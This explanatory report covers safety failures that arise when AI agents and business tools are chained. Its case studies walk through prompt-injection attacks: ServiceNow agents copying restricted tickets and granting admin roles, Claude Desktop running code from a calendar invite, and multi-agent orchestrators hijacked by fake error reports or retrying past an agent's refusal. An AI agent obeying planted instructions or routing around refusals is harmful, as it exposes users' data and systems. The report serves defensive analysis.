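# Safety risks that arise only when several AI models and business tools are chained together

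## How chained AI workflows work, and why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A chained workflow is a series of steps in which each step's output feeds the next. AI models do some of the steps, and ordinary software does the rest. Companies use such workflows to answer customers, sort invoices and update sales records. Many build them on no-code platforms, which let people assemble a workflow by clicking and describing what they want, with little or no programming. The connected models, tools, permissions and data together form a composed system.

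A chained system can fail in ways that none of its parts would alone. For example, it can send private records to a stranger even though the step that read the records and the step that sent the message both worked as intended. One of the central research problems listed in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is that safe components can still interact unsafely when a model chains them.

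### From a customer's email to a reply

A customer of a small online furniture shop emails to ask where her table is. The email's arrival is the trigger, the event that starts the workflow, and every step after it runs without anyone at the shop being involved. A language model reads the email and writes a two-line summary with the order number and the question. Another model uses the summary to search the customer database and drafts an answer from the record it finds. Ordinary software then sends the draft to the address the email came from.

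The shop's workflow reaches its mailbox and database through connectors, ready-made links that let a workflow or an AI model read from or act in another service. A connector needs permission, usually in the form of an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service act in a user's account at another without the password. The shop's owner clicks "Allow" once, the email provider issues the token, and the workflow platform keeps it. The permission is often much wider than the job requires. A token that lets the workflow read one email about one table will normally let it read the rest of the inbox too. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) attributes this to haste, because broad keys are the fastest way to get a demonstration working and then stay in place when the system goes live.

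The model that searches the database is an agent, an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. The summarising model is not an agent because it only shortens text. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives customer support as a typical business use, with agents that retrieve order data to handle bookings and cancellations.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a database itself. That is done by the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and permissions. When the model writes a request for a tool in the agreed format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data,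 which makes it easy to add another tool.

A chained workflow also needs an orchestrator, the component that determines which agent or tool runs next. In the furniture shop, the orchestrator is a fixed list of steps: summarise, look up, send. In more flexible systems, the orchestrator is itself a model, so nobody can write down in advance the order in which the tools will run.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

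By the time the agent drafts its reply, its context (the text a model takes in before it writes) contains trusted and untrusted material side by side: the shop's instructions, a summary of a stranger's email and a database record. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the standard design as one in which the harness accumulates tool requests and results and passes them back into the model's context.

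A language model has no built-in way to separate data from instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions, or mark the parts of the input that come from outside, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

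Older software had a similar problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces many familiar security flaws to the mixing of data with commands. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solve this by fixing in advance which part is the command, so the database treats everything else as a plain value. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent solution.

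In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content and a model obeys them when it reads that content while doing a task for someone else. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with direct prompt injection, where the attacker types to the model. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim, and a single poisoned document can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

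A model may well ignore most planted instructions, but David C points out that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A business that runs every incoming email through a model is at risk if even one version works.

### Borrowed authority

How much a planted instruction matters depends on what the model that obeys it can do. The customer has no right to open the shop's database. The agent has. If her email can get the agent to look up a different customer and tell her what it finds, she has achieved privilege escalation, which means gaining the power to read or do something that one's own permissions forbid. (Brodt and colleagues use the phrase differently, for getting a model to drop its safety training.)

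The agent in that case is a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

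Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. It "became wrong", he says, when the engineers added the permission. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from both its user and its owner, and had no way to specify whose it was using.

The shop's agent has the same problem, but it is harder to fix. Hardy could repair his compiler by making it present a specific authority for each file it wrote. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because no such repair can be made in the model itself.

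A trust boundary is the point where data passes from a less trusted source into a part of the system with more power. The shop's workflow has an obvious one where the email enters, and another where the summary reaches the agent. The second is much easier to overlook because by then the text looks like the shop's own work. According to RK, a model that summarises an untrusted document and passes the summary to an agent with write access in effect lets an outsider influence a system they were never given permission to touch.

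### Three acceptable powers and one path out

The argument that safe parts can make an unsafe whole is easiest to follow one power at a time. The shop's workflow reads text from strangers, because anyone may write to a shop. It reads private data, because nobody can answer a question about an order without seeing the order. And it sends messages. Consider each alone:

- A model that reads strangers' emails and writes summaries can write a bad summary. It holds no secrets and has no way to send any.
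- An agent that searches the database for the shop's staff holds secrets, but no stranger can address it and it sends nothing out.
- A connector that sends messages carries only what the shop gives it.

A reviewer would have good reason to approve all of these. Joining any two is still not enough for theft. If a system reads strangers' text and can search the database, an attacker might steer a search but would never see the result. If it can search the database and send mail, it could send private data out, but no outsider can make it do so. If it reads strangers' text and can send mail, an attacker might get the shop to send something foolish in its own name, but the message would contain no customer's record.

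Together, all three give an attacker a way to steal data. The stranger's words reach the model, the model can use its authority to get the data, and the connector can send it out. In the furniture shop, the data would go to the attacker's own inbox, because the workflow replies to whoever wrote.

This shows that a path exists, but an attacker may not get through it. The model may ignore the planted instruction, the database may release only the record that matches the sender's address, and some designers don't allow the three powers to be combined at all. But the separate approvals are not evidence either way, because none of the reviews covered the whole path.

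The argument does not depend on an attacker, either. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a file reader and a web client, each of which passes its own security check. Together they let the agent read an internal document and post it to an outside server. On this account, the threat can arise simply because nobody can predict which tools the agent will call. In a second example, the data stays inside the company, but a database tool cleared for confidential data passes its results to a planning tool that lacks the access controls such data requires.

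Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this innocent kind of leak in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a matching lunch, the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history contains a query about non-compete clauses. No single result reveals much, but the assistant combines them, infers that the user may be looking for another job, and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

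Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 cases on this pattern, checking that no single tool result supported the sensitive conclusion but some combination of results did. Across six models, the final answer disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases on average. This rate is not an estimate for real offices, because the cases were synthetic and every one contained a secret to find. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks, so almost all the leaks occurred in tasks they completed.

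### Which failures need the connection

A compositional failure appears when the parts of a workflow are joined and disappears when the same parts run separately. Other failures in a chained workflow come from a single part. If the summarising model gets an order number wrong even when it runs alone on the same email, the fault is in the model. If a connector has a bug that lets anyone log in, the fault is in the connector. One incident can involve both kinds of failure. If a later step treats the model's wrong order number as correct and refunds the wrong person, the refund is a compositional failure, even though the model alone caused the original error.

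Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, turned this into a strict test. They studied agents whose harness gains new memories, prompts, skills and tools with experience. For each pair of changes, they compared four set-ups: neither change, each change by itself, and both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three and unsafe in the last, and the record of its actions showed that the combination was responsible. In a simple example, one change adds Bob to the group of people who may see bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each change is harmless by itself, but together they expose the account to Bob.

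They found 43 such pairs without planting any malicious changes. The rate varied widely between test collections: 22 of 157 eligible pairs in a simulated bank, 2 of 11 in another collection, and 19 of 1,243 in a much broader one. These results show that the problem can occur even when every part has passed, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in business, because the rates varied so much and the tests used only one underlying model.

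A data leak caused by prompt injection passes this test, even though the underlying defect is in the model, which can confuse instructions with data in any chatbot. That confusion can cause a leak only when the model is connected to a source of data, such as a database, and a way to send it out, such as email.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) provides a looser measure. It automatically searched 20 popular agent applications for vulnerabilities and found 365 across 19 of them. Of these vulnerabilities, 82.74% required more than one tool. The search was designed to find multi-tool vulnerabilities, so this percentage probably overstates how common they are. Some may also be ordinary bugs in a single tool that can only be reached through a chain, which the stricter test would exclude.

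### The older lesson from telephones and email

Software engineers knew about this problem long before language models. In telephone systems it is called feature interaction. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality added to a base system. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) note in *Feature Interaction* that developers usually build and test features in isolation, and they give an example of how this can go wrong. Anna has blocked outgoing calls to Carl. Ben forwards his calls to Carl when his line is busy. Anna rings Ben while he is on the phone. Both features are correct, but Anna's block fails if the system forwards the call, and Ben's forwarding fails if it does not.

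The same problem occurs in email. Calder and Miller (2003), in *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*, modelled five features (encryption, decryption, filtering, forwarding and automatic replies) and found eight interactions, such as when two users forward their mail to each other.

Parts can also clash because their makers made conflicting assumptions. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) described building a design tool from four existing pieces of software, all well used in earlier projects. They expected the work to take six months, but it took two years and nearly five person-years of effort. They attributed almost all the trouble to unstated assumptions that conflicted, such as which piece controlled the program's main sequence of events. In a follow-up, also titled *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) identified trust between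 components as a new form of the problem. A component built for a trusted environment is unsafe in a hostile one, while a component hardened against every threat is slow and expensive. The furniture shop's agent would be unsafe in this way if its builder assumed that only staff would give it work.

### How the tests multiply

Testing the combinations as well as the parts would help, but the number of tests grows quickly. Ten tools need ten tests if each is tested alone. Any of the ten can feed any of the other nine, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. Order matters because a database that feeds an email tool poses a different risk from an email tool that feeds a database. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 chains of three and 5,040 chains of four, even if no tool appears twice. If each tool has just two permission settings, read-only and read-write, the 90 pairs become 360.

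Most of these combinations are harmless. For telephones and email, Calder and Miller could reasonably check only pairs of features, because earlier evidence suggested that a clash among three features almost always shows up between two of them. The check took their computer one night.

The shortcut probably does not carry over. The stranger's path through the furniture shop needs all three powers, so every pair would pass a test for stolen records. Schneider and colleagues give a simpler case with three tools and three network zones. One tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and the last in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. Zhang and colleagues looked directly for three-way failures and found 18 cases where each change and each pair of changes was safe but all three together were not. In the simulated bank, 15 of the 138 trios that had passed every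 test of single changes and pairs failed this way.

The number of possible combinations also grows while the system is in use. Zhang and colleagues calculate it as 3*n*² + *n*³ for a harness with three kinds of component and *n* versions of each, counting every selection that draws on at least two kinds. With ten versions of each, there are 1,300 combinations, and one new memory adds another 120. Testing the whole system before release can miss a dangerous combination, because two parts can be present in every trial without any task using both. They may then be used together for the first time on a customer's request.

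## ServiceNow and Claude Desktop: a harmless tool that could call on a powerful one

Two security companies have shown how such a combination can arise in products businesses already use. In both cases, a model doing a routine job read text that an outsider or a junior user could have written, then called a much more powerful tool that the job did not need. Both vendors replied that their products were working as intended. The findings come from the researchers' own tests, and neither report describes a real victim.

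### How one ServiceNow agent finds another

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run their help desks. An employee with a broken laptop opens a ticket, a record describing the problem, for support staff to work through. ServiceNow's AI features, called Now Assist, include agents that sort and summarise tickets and change records.

Agent discovery lets these agents get help from one another even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, described how it works. One component passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When that component needs an agent for a task, a second one, the orchestrator, searches for the most suitable agent. AppOmni says most users, and even administrators, don't realise these components exist.

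Three conditions must hold before one agent can call on another, and ServiceNow's default settings met all of them:

- The underlying model must support agent discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model, which was the default, or one from Azure OpenAI. Both supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. Agents that a customer deploys to the same chat assistant join one team automatically, often without the customer noticing.
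- The agents must be discoverable. ServiceNow marks an agent as discoverable when the customer publishes it.

Suppose an administrator publishes one agent in March to summarise tickets and another in June to edit records. The two can now work together, although nobody has decided that they should.

### A ticket that copied another ticket

Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the problem, tested it with two agents that came with the product. One read support tickets and categorised them. The other could read, create and update records in a large group of tables that included the tickets. Costello published both to a chat channel that only an administrator could use, then created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's.

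As the ordinary user, Costello opened a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy in the text of another ticket, which this user was not allowed to see. The administrator then used the categorising agent on the new ticket. That agent could not copy the text, but the orchestrator could find the record-management agent, which could. The restricted text ended up in the ordinary user's ticket.

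At every step, the person whose authority applied was entitled to do what the system did:

| Step | Whose authority applied | Why the system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary user opens a ticket containing instructions | The ordinary user's | This user may open tickets |
| The categorising agent reads the ticket | The administrator's | The administrator may read it |
| The orchestrator brings in the record-management agent | The administrator's | The agents are discoverable and in the same team |
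| The record-management agent reads the forbidden ticket | The administrator's | The administrator may read it |
| The record-management agent copies the text into the first ticket | The administrator's | The administrator may edit it |
| The ordinary user reads the first ticket again | The ordinary user's | It is this user's own ticket |

The middle of the table follows from how Now Assist agents get their privileges. Unless a customer configures them otherwise, they run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text they are reading. ServiceNow's access rules had correctly stopped the ordinary user from opening the forbidden ticket. But when the agent tried to open the same ticket, the rules checked whether the administrator, who had started the interaction, could see it.

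This is a confused deputy, but Hardy's compiler had the same permissions whoever was using it, whereas a Now Assist agent has those of its current user. So whether the same planted text is dangerous depends on who uses the agent. If a colleague with as few rights as the attacker had used the agents on that ticket, the access rules would have blocked the copying. An attacker therefore wants someone with more access to handle the ticket, which is likely at a help desk because support staff usually have more access than the people they support.

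Unlike the data theft in the furniture shop, which required a connector that could send messages, Costello's test needed no outgoing message, because the text passed through a field that the ordinary user could already read. A reviewer who looked only for agents with email or web access would have missed this path. In other tests, Costello used email to send out the contents of records, and got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, which the user would keep after the conversation ended.

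The leak may not have needed both agents. The record-management agent could read tickets itself, so the planted text might also have worked if the administrator had used that agent directly. AppOmni warns that any agent is susceptible if its job involves reading text that its user did not write. Agent discovery let the attack start from a much more ordinary request, because the administrator only had to ask for a ticket to be categorised, which nobody would think of as risky. AppOmni showed that the attack was possible but published neither a success rate nor a comparison with the agents in separate teams, so its reliability is unknown.

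### Why the injection filter did not help

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) describes one such protection, Now Assist Guardian, which uses a small language model to monitor AI interactions for offensive content, prompt injection and sensitive topics.

AppOmni does not explain why the filter let the ticket through. One likely reason is that the planted request looked like ordinary office work, since support staff often copy details from one ticket to another. To detect that this user should not see the text, a filter would need to check not just the wording but also who wrote the instruction, what that person may read and where the copied text will end up.

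A filter also doesn't change what the agents can do. If it misses an instruction, the categorising agent can still call on the record-management agent, and both still act as the administrator. AppOmni concludes that how a customer configures its agents matters as much as protections in their prompts, and that configuration is sometimes more effective.

The three defaults connected the two agents, but they may not have been enough to cause the leak. According to AppOmni, the attack succeeds only when the tools run autonomously, without asking the user to approve each step. In supervised mode, the administrator could have noticed that a request to categorise a ticket had turned into a request to edit one. A separate setting can force all of an agent's tools to run autonomously if any of them does, but it is off by default. AppOmni does not say whether the tool that edited the ticket was autonomous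 by default or because Costello configured it that way.

### ServiceNow's reply, and a related flaw that it patched

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make the risk clearer. In a statement that The Hacker News published, Costello said that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" resulting from certain default options, and found the discovery more alarming for that reason.

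The company responded very differently to a flaw that AppOmni reported privately in October 2025 and published in January 2026. The flaw involved Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which follows prewritten scripts. ServiceNow had extended the chatbot's outside connection to reach AI agents as well. The new connection used the same secret key for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of the sender's identity. Anyone who had the key and knew an employee's address could send messages as that employee.

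This was an ordinary security bug in one part of the system, and AppOmni judged that it posed relatively little risk by itself. An impostor could send a misleading message to support staff but could not see the reply. The harm became severe because the same connection could start AI agents, including the record-management agent. Without an account, Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new user with full administrator powers. The takeover required both the impersonation bug and the agent, so it was a compositional failure even though one part was plainly defective.

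Supervised mode did not prevent the attack. The agent's tool for creating records was supervised, and it paused for confirmation. But ServiceNow's software had identified the impostor as the administrator, so it accepted the impostor's approval.

The connection could also run any active agent, deployed or not, if the user had the necessary permissions. AppOmni says the general view was that an agent could run outside of testing only after someone had deployed it to a channel with Now Assist enabled. A customer who had left the record-management agent unused might still have been exposed.

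ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after AppOmni reported it, replacing the shared key and removing the record-management agent. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* (2026) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that ServiceNow had no evidence of anyone exploiting it before the fix. The removed agent was also the powerful one in the agent-discovery test. But customers can still build agents with the same powers, so AppOmni considers the repair incomplete.

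A broader change followed in December 2025. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, announced role masking, which limits how much of a user's authority an agent can borrow. A role in ServiceNow is a bundle of permissions. Without a mask, an agent gets every role its user has. With one, it gets only the roles that appear both in the user's own set and on a list approved for that agent:

agent's roles = user's roles ∩ approved roles

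If an administrator has roles for managing accounts, reading personnel files and editing tickets, but the approved list contains only ticket editing, the agent can only edit tickets. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists role masking as on by default and warns that agents without it may cause privilege escalation and accidental data exposure.

Costello's tests are a useful way to judge role masking, although Chen does not present it as a response to AppOmni. A sensible mask would probably have stopped an agent from making someone an administrator, because an agent that manages tickets does not need that power. It would probably not have stopped the copying, which required only the ability to read and edit tickets, and such an agent must have that ability. The formula includes the user's roles and the agent's approved roles, but no information about the person who wrote the ticket.

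According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (2026), role masking is not available when a customer gives an agent its own identity. Such an agent has a fixed set of roles, which may exceed those of the person using it. It is closer to Hardy's compiler, since its authority stays the same whoever asks.

Outsiders have little other evidence for judging these agents. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, found no published safety evaluations and no outside testing for its ServiceNow entry. It lists AppOmni's agent-discovery finding as risk research, not as an incident.

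### From a calendar entry to running code

In the Claude Desktop case, the text came from a calendar and the powerful tool could run programs. Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for using its Claude models on a personal computer. Desktop extensions run on the user's machine and add tools to the application through MCP. People had found such tools too hard to install, often having to edit configuration files by hand, so Anthropic introduced extensions that install in one click.

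LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a test in which one tool gave Claude access to Google Calendar and another, Desktop Commander, could run commands on the computer. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download some code and run it, and Claude followed them. Running code of one's choosing on someone else's computer is called remote code execution, and it can give an attacker control of the machine.

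LayerX points out that a human assistant would have taken the request to mean sorting out the schedule. The vague wording probably helped the attack, because tasks listed in the calendar could look like what the user wanted done. LayerX says it disguised nothing in the event and used no special phrasing to manipulate the model.

Other people can add events to a user's calendar by sending invitations, so the text crossed a trust boundary when it passed from the calendar to a tool with the user's own permissions on the computer. Claude's desktop extensions ran without a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. LayerX contrasts them with Chrome extensions, which are sandboxed. Depending on what it was built to do, a desktop extension could read files, use stored passwords or change system settings.

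The furniture shop's workflow needed three separate capabilities to leak a record. In LayerX's test, two tools were enough, because a tool that can run any program can both read private files and send them over the internet. The number of tools in a system is therefore a poor guide to its risk when one of them can do almost anything.

The attack still needed several things to be in place:

- The user had connected Claude to a calendar that the attacker could write to.
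- The user had installed a tool that could run code. Geordie AI, another company in the AI security business, stresses that Claude Desktop cannot do this in its default installation.
- The user had allowed that tool to run without asking first.
- The user asked Claude to look at the calendar and act on what it found.

LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but it does not say how many of those users had both a calendar connection and a tool able to run code, or how many had turned off the approval requests. The number of users exposed to this attack could therefore be much smaller than 10,000.

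LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for rating security flaws. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, said he had assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the scale. Under version 3.0, a flaw can score 10 only if the attack requires no action by the user; otherwise the maximum is 9.6. LayerX's score and its description of the attack as "zero-click" therefore depend on not counting the user's request to Claude as an action. That is defensible, since people make such requests every day and this one gave no hint of danger, but the attack did require it.

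### What the user had agreed to

LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic, which, in LayerX's words, "decided not to fix it at this time". Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks that a product's makers undertake to defend against. It described the extensions as a local development tool. It said users choose which extensions to install and what to permit, and should be as careful with them as with any other third-party software.

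CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reported that no one interviewed, including Anthropic, disputed the facts. Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary. She also said that prompt injection affects all language models, and that Anthropic and the rest of the industry were working on it.

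LayerX says that no confirmation request appeared, while Anthropic says that the user must have given permission for the tools to run without one. Both statements can be true, because a user who has already told Claude Desktop to stop asking will see no request during the attack.

The disagreement is about what that earlier permission covered. A user who lets Desktop Commander run freely probably pictures Claude running commands to carry out the user's own requests. But the same permission also lets Claude run commands it finds in a stranger's calendar invitation, because the permission applies to the tool regardless of where the instruction came from.

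Paz told CSO Online that rival products handle this better. In his tests, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet asked for permission before the model went beyond the user's explicit instruction. His colleague Eyal Arazi said most competitors build their agents into browsers, where a sandbox limits the damage. If they are right, Anthropic had a workable alternative. But the article gives no details of the tests, and LayerX sells browser security, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the browser as the natural place to control AI.

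Outside experts interviewed by CSO Online disagreed about how much to blame Anthropic. Roy Ben Alta, the chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai, argued that nobody can "fix" an agent's ability to chain actions, because that is what agents are for. He wanted Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries, but he thought companies bore much of the responsibility for controlling which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, argued that Anthropic could not present the lack of a sandbox here as simply how agents work, because it had already built one for Claude Code, its programming tool. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, blamed the industry more broadly, saying that AI companies lacked a common standard to build to.

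Lambros's argument is stronger than Ben Alta's. An agent must be able to pass results from one tool to another to be of much use, but a product can let Claude copy a calendar entry into an email and still require approval before a calendar entry leads to a command. Lambros called this missing step a confirmation gate. Paz thought a proper repair would take weeks and force a full redesign, which may help explain Anthropic's reluctance, though Anthropic did not give this as its reason.

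Anthropic has since changed some of the controls around extensions, but has not presented the changes as a response to LayerX. It announced in its *Release notes* for May 2026 that administrators on its Enterprise plan could choose which connectors, and which tools within them, were available to people in each role. In June, it stopped deployments it labels "3P" from installing extensions from local files. A company can use controls like these to keep a command-running tool away from staff who don't need it, but they give less protection to someone who needs both that tool and a calendar.

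Anthropic's current guide to custom connectors and desktop extensions says that an extension runs with the user's permissions. It warns of prompt injection, says that Claude has built-in protections, and advises people to choose "Always allow" only for servers they trust. Users can block individual tools or switch a connector off for one conversation. The guide describes no setting that would let Claude use both the calendar and the command tool while preventing calendar text from triggering commands.

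### Misconfiguration or design flaw?

By default, ServiceNow used a model that supported agent discovery, grouped the agents into a team and made them discoverable. A customer could have all three settings without touching any of them. AppOmni classifies the problem as a misconfiguration, but that word usually means that a customer chose another setting over a safe one, so it describes agent discovery poorly. It fits the unsupervised tool better, at least if a customer had turned supervision off.

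It fits Claude Desktop better too. The user in LayerX's test had to deliberately install a tool that could run code and deliberately waive the approval requests, though one-click installation makes it easier to end up with such a set-up by accident. Geordie AI concluded that desktop extensions do not introduce a fundamentally new vulnerability but do let people accumulate tools without any security review. It also warned that people may assume someone has vetted everything in an official marketplace. That assumption has some basis, since Anthropic describes the tools in its directory as "Anthropic-reviewed", but such a review covers only one extension at a time.

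Customers could have blocked either path, but only if they knew it was there. ServiceNow customers could have put the two agents in separate teams or supervised the one that edited records, and Claude users could have kept approval requests on for Desktop Commander. But ServiceNow's agents discovered each other in the background, and Claude chose its own sequence of tools after the user had asked about a calendar. To call the result a misconfiguration is to expect customers to foresee connections that the products were designed to make for them.

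The case for calling this a design flaw is therefore stronger against ServiceNow, because its own defaults made the connection. Anthropic's position is more reasonable up to a point, since users have a command-running tool only if they install one. But the permissions it relies on cannot be set the way most users would want, so that the tool runs commands for them but not for whoever sends an invitation.

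AppOmni and LayerX had a commercial reason to make the problems sound serious, because both sell protection against prompt injection. AppOmni announced its product for ServiceNow's agents on 19 November 2025, and its report on agent discovery recommends that product by name. This is a reason to discount the more sweeping language, such as LayerX's advice not to use MCP connectors on any system where security matters. It casts little doubt on the behaviour itself, which ServiceNow and Anthropic both accepted. Those two vendors also had an interest in calling the behaviour intended, because a company that admits to a flaw is expected to fix it.

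For customers, the main practical difference between the two labels is who has to act. ServiceNow accepted that the impersonation bug was a flaw and repaired most of the systems it hosts within a week, with no work required from those customers. It decided that agent discovery was working as intended, so it changed the documentation instead. That protects only the customers who read it, work out which of their agents can find each other, and change the settings.

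## The Cornell Tech experiment: teams of agents that did what their members refused to do

The ServiceNow and Claude Desktop tests showed that harm was possible, but neither AppOmni nor LayerX measured how often an attacker would succeed. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), researchers at Cornell Tech, had already measured this for teams of agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They gave the teams harmless tasks that involved a hostile file or web page, then counted how often the teams ran the attacker's code. Many teams ran it, including some whose members resisted ordinary prompt injection or refused to do anything harmful.

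### Three frameworks, four models and one measure of success

A multi-agent framework is software for building a team of agents. The researchers chose three open-source frameworks: Microsoft's AutoGen; CrewAI, which organises agents into "crews" with set roles; and MetaGPT, which models its teams on a software company. A typical team has one agent that reads files, one that browses the web, and one that writes and runs code.

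Frameworks differ in how their orchestrators work, and AutoGen alone offers several kinds. In one, a model reads the conversation so far and picks the next agent. Magentic-One, a more elaborate one, writes a plan, assigns the steps to agents, checks progress after each step, and revises the plan when something fails.

The teams ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attacker controlled only the file or page that the user's task involved, and could not alter the agents, their instructions or the user's request. An attack succeeded if the attacker's code ran. Some set-ups run code in a sandbox called a container, but hostile code can still steal any data the user has put in it.

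Averaged across the models, malicious web pages succeeded 45% to 64% of the time. For teams built on GPT-4o, the rate was 58% to 90%, depending on the orchestrator. Some pairings of model and orchestrator ran the code in every trial. Earlier injection attacks almost never succeeded against the same systems, so a company that tested its agents only with those attacks would have concluded that the agents were safe.

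### Data and coordination metadata

Agents in a team exchange two kinds of information. Data is the material of the task, such as the prices in a supplier's list. Coordination metadata is information about how the work is going, such as a status report or an error message. The orchestrator needs the data to write its answer and the metadata to decide what to do next.

Suppose the furniture shop asks a team of agents to summarise a supplier's price list. The file agent replies with the prices and adds that the last page would not open. The prices are data and the remark about the last page is metadata. A good orchestrator will act on the remark, perhaps by asking the code agent to convert the file into another format.

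The file agent's error reports and the contents of the files it reads both reach the orchestrator as ordinary text in the same message. If a hostile price list contains something that looks like an error report, the file agent may pass it on as part of the file's contents. The orchestrator may then be unable to tell whether the file agent met an error or only read about one. Conventional software avoids this problem by keeping the two apart. When a program fails to open a file, the operating system returns an error code through a channel that the file's contents cannot affect.

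Triedman and colleagues call their attack control-flow hijacking. A program's control flow is the order in which its steps run. In older attacks of this name, an intruder makes a program jump to instructions the intruder chose. In a team of agents, the attacker uses false metadata to change which agent works next and what the orchestrator asks it to do.

A typical injection tells a model to drop the user's task and do something else, which developers train models to resist. This attack probably worked where earlier ones failed because a false error report appears to be about the user's own task. It describes an obstacle, and orchestrators are designed to get past obstacles. The file agent does nothing forbidden by reporting what it found. The orchestrator also treats the report as more reliable than a stranger's file because it comes from another agent on its team, an effect that Triedman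 and colleagues call laundering.

### A new route through the same team

The researchers model a multi-agent system as a directed graph, in which each point is an agent and each arrow shows that one agent can pass messages or work to another. A task's control flow is its route along the arrows.

Take a team with an orchestrator and three specialists, where each specialist communicates only with the orchestrator. It has six arrows, one in each direction for every specialist. The two routes below begin in the same way:

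- Expected route for a summary: orchestrator → file agent → orchestrator → user
- Hijacked route: orchestrator → file agent → orchestrator → code agent

Every connection in the hijacked route existed before the attack, and the team needs all of them for legitimate work. The attacker only influences which one the orchestrator follows.

One exposed agent can endanger the rest because the graph connects every specialist to every other in two steps, through the orchestrator. An agent that reads outside material therefore gives an attacker a path to the code agent. The code agent may never see the hostile file. It receives a request from the orchestrator, its normal source of orders, so the orchestrator acts as a confused deputy. ServiceNow's agent discovery creates the same kind of connection.

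### When one agent refuses

In some of the Cornell runs, an agent refused to carry out the harmful step and the team completed it anyway. An orchestrator can treat a refusal much like a report that a page failed to load, because in both cases the step is not done. It may then reword the request, try another method or turn to another agent. The refusal applies only to the agent that made it, and the orchestrator can still send work to the code agent.

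Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a fairly cautious model to comply. Suppose an agent refuses such a request four times out of five, and each attempt is independent. If the orchestrator sends the request three times, the chance that the agent complies at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has its earlier refusal in context may repeat it, but a second agent may start without that history.

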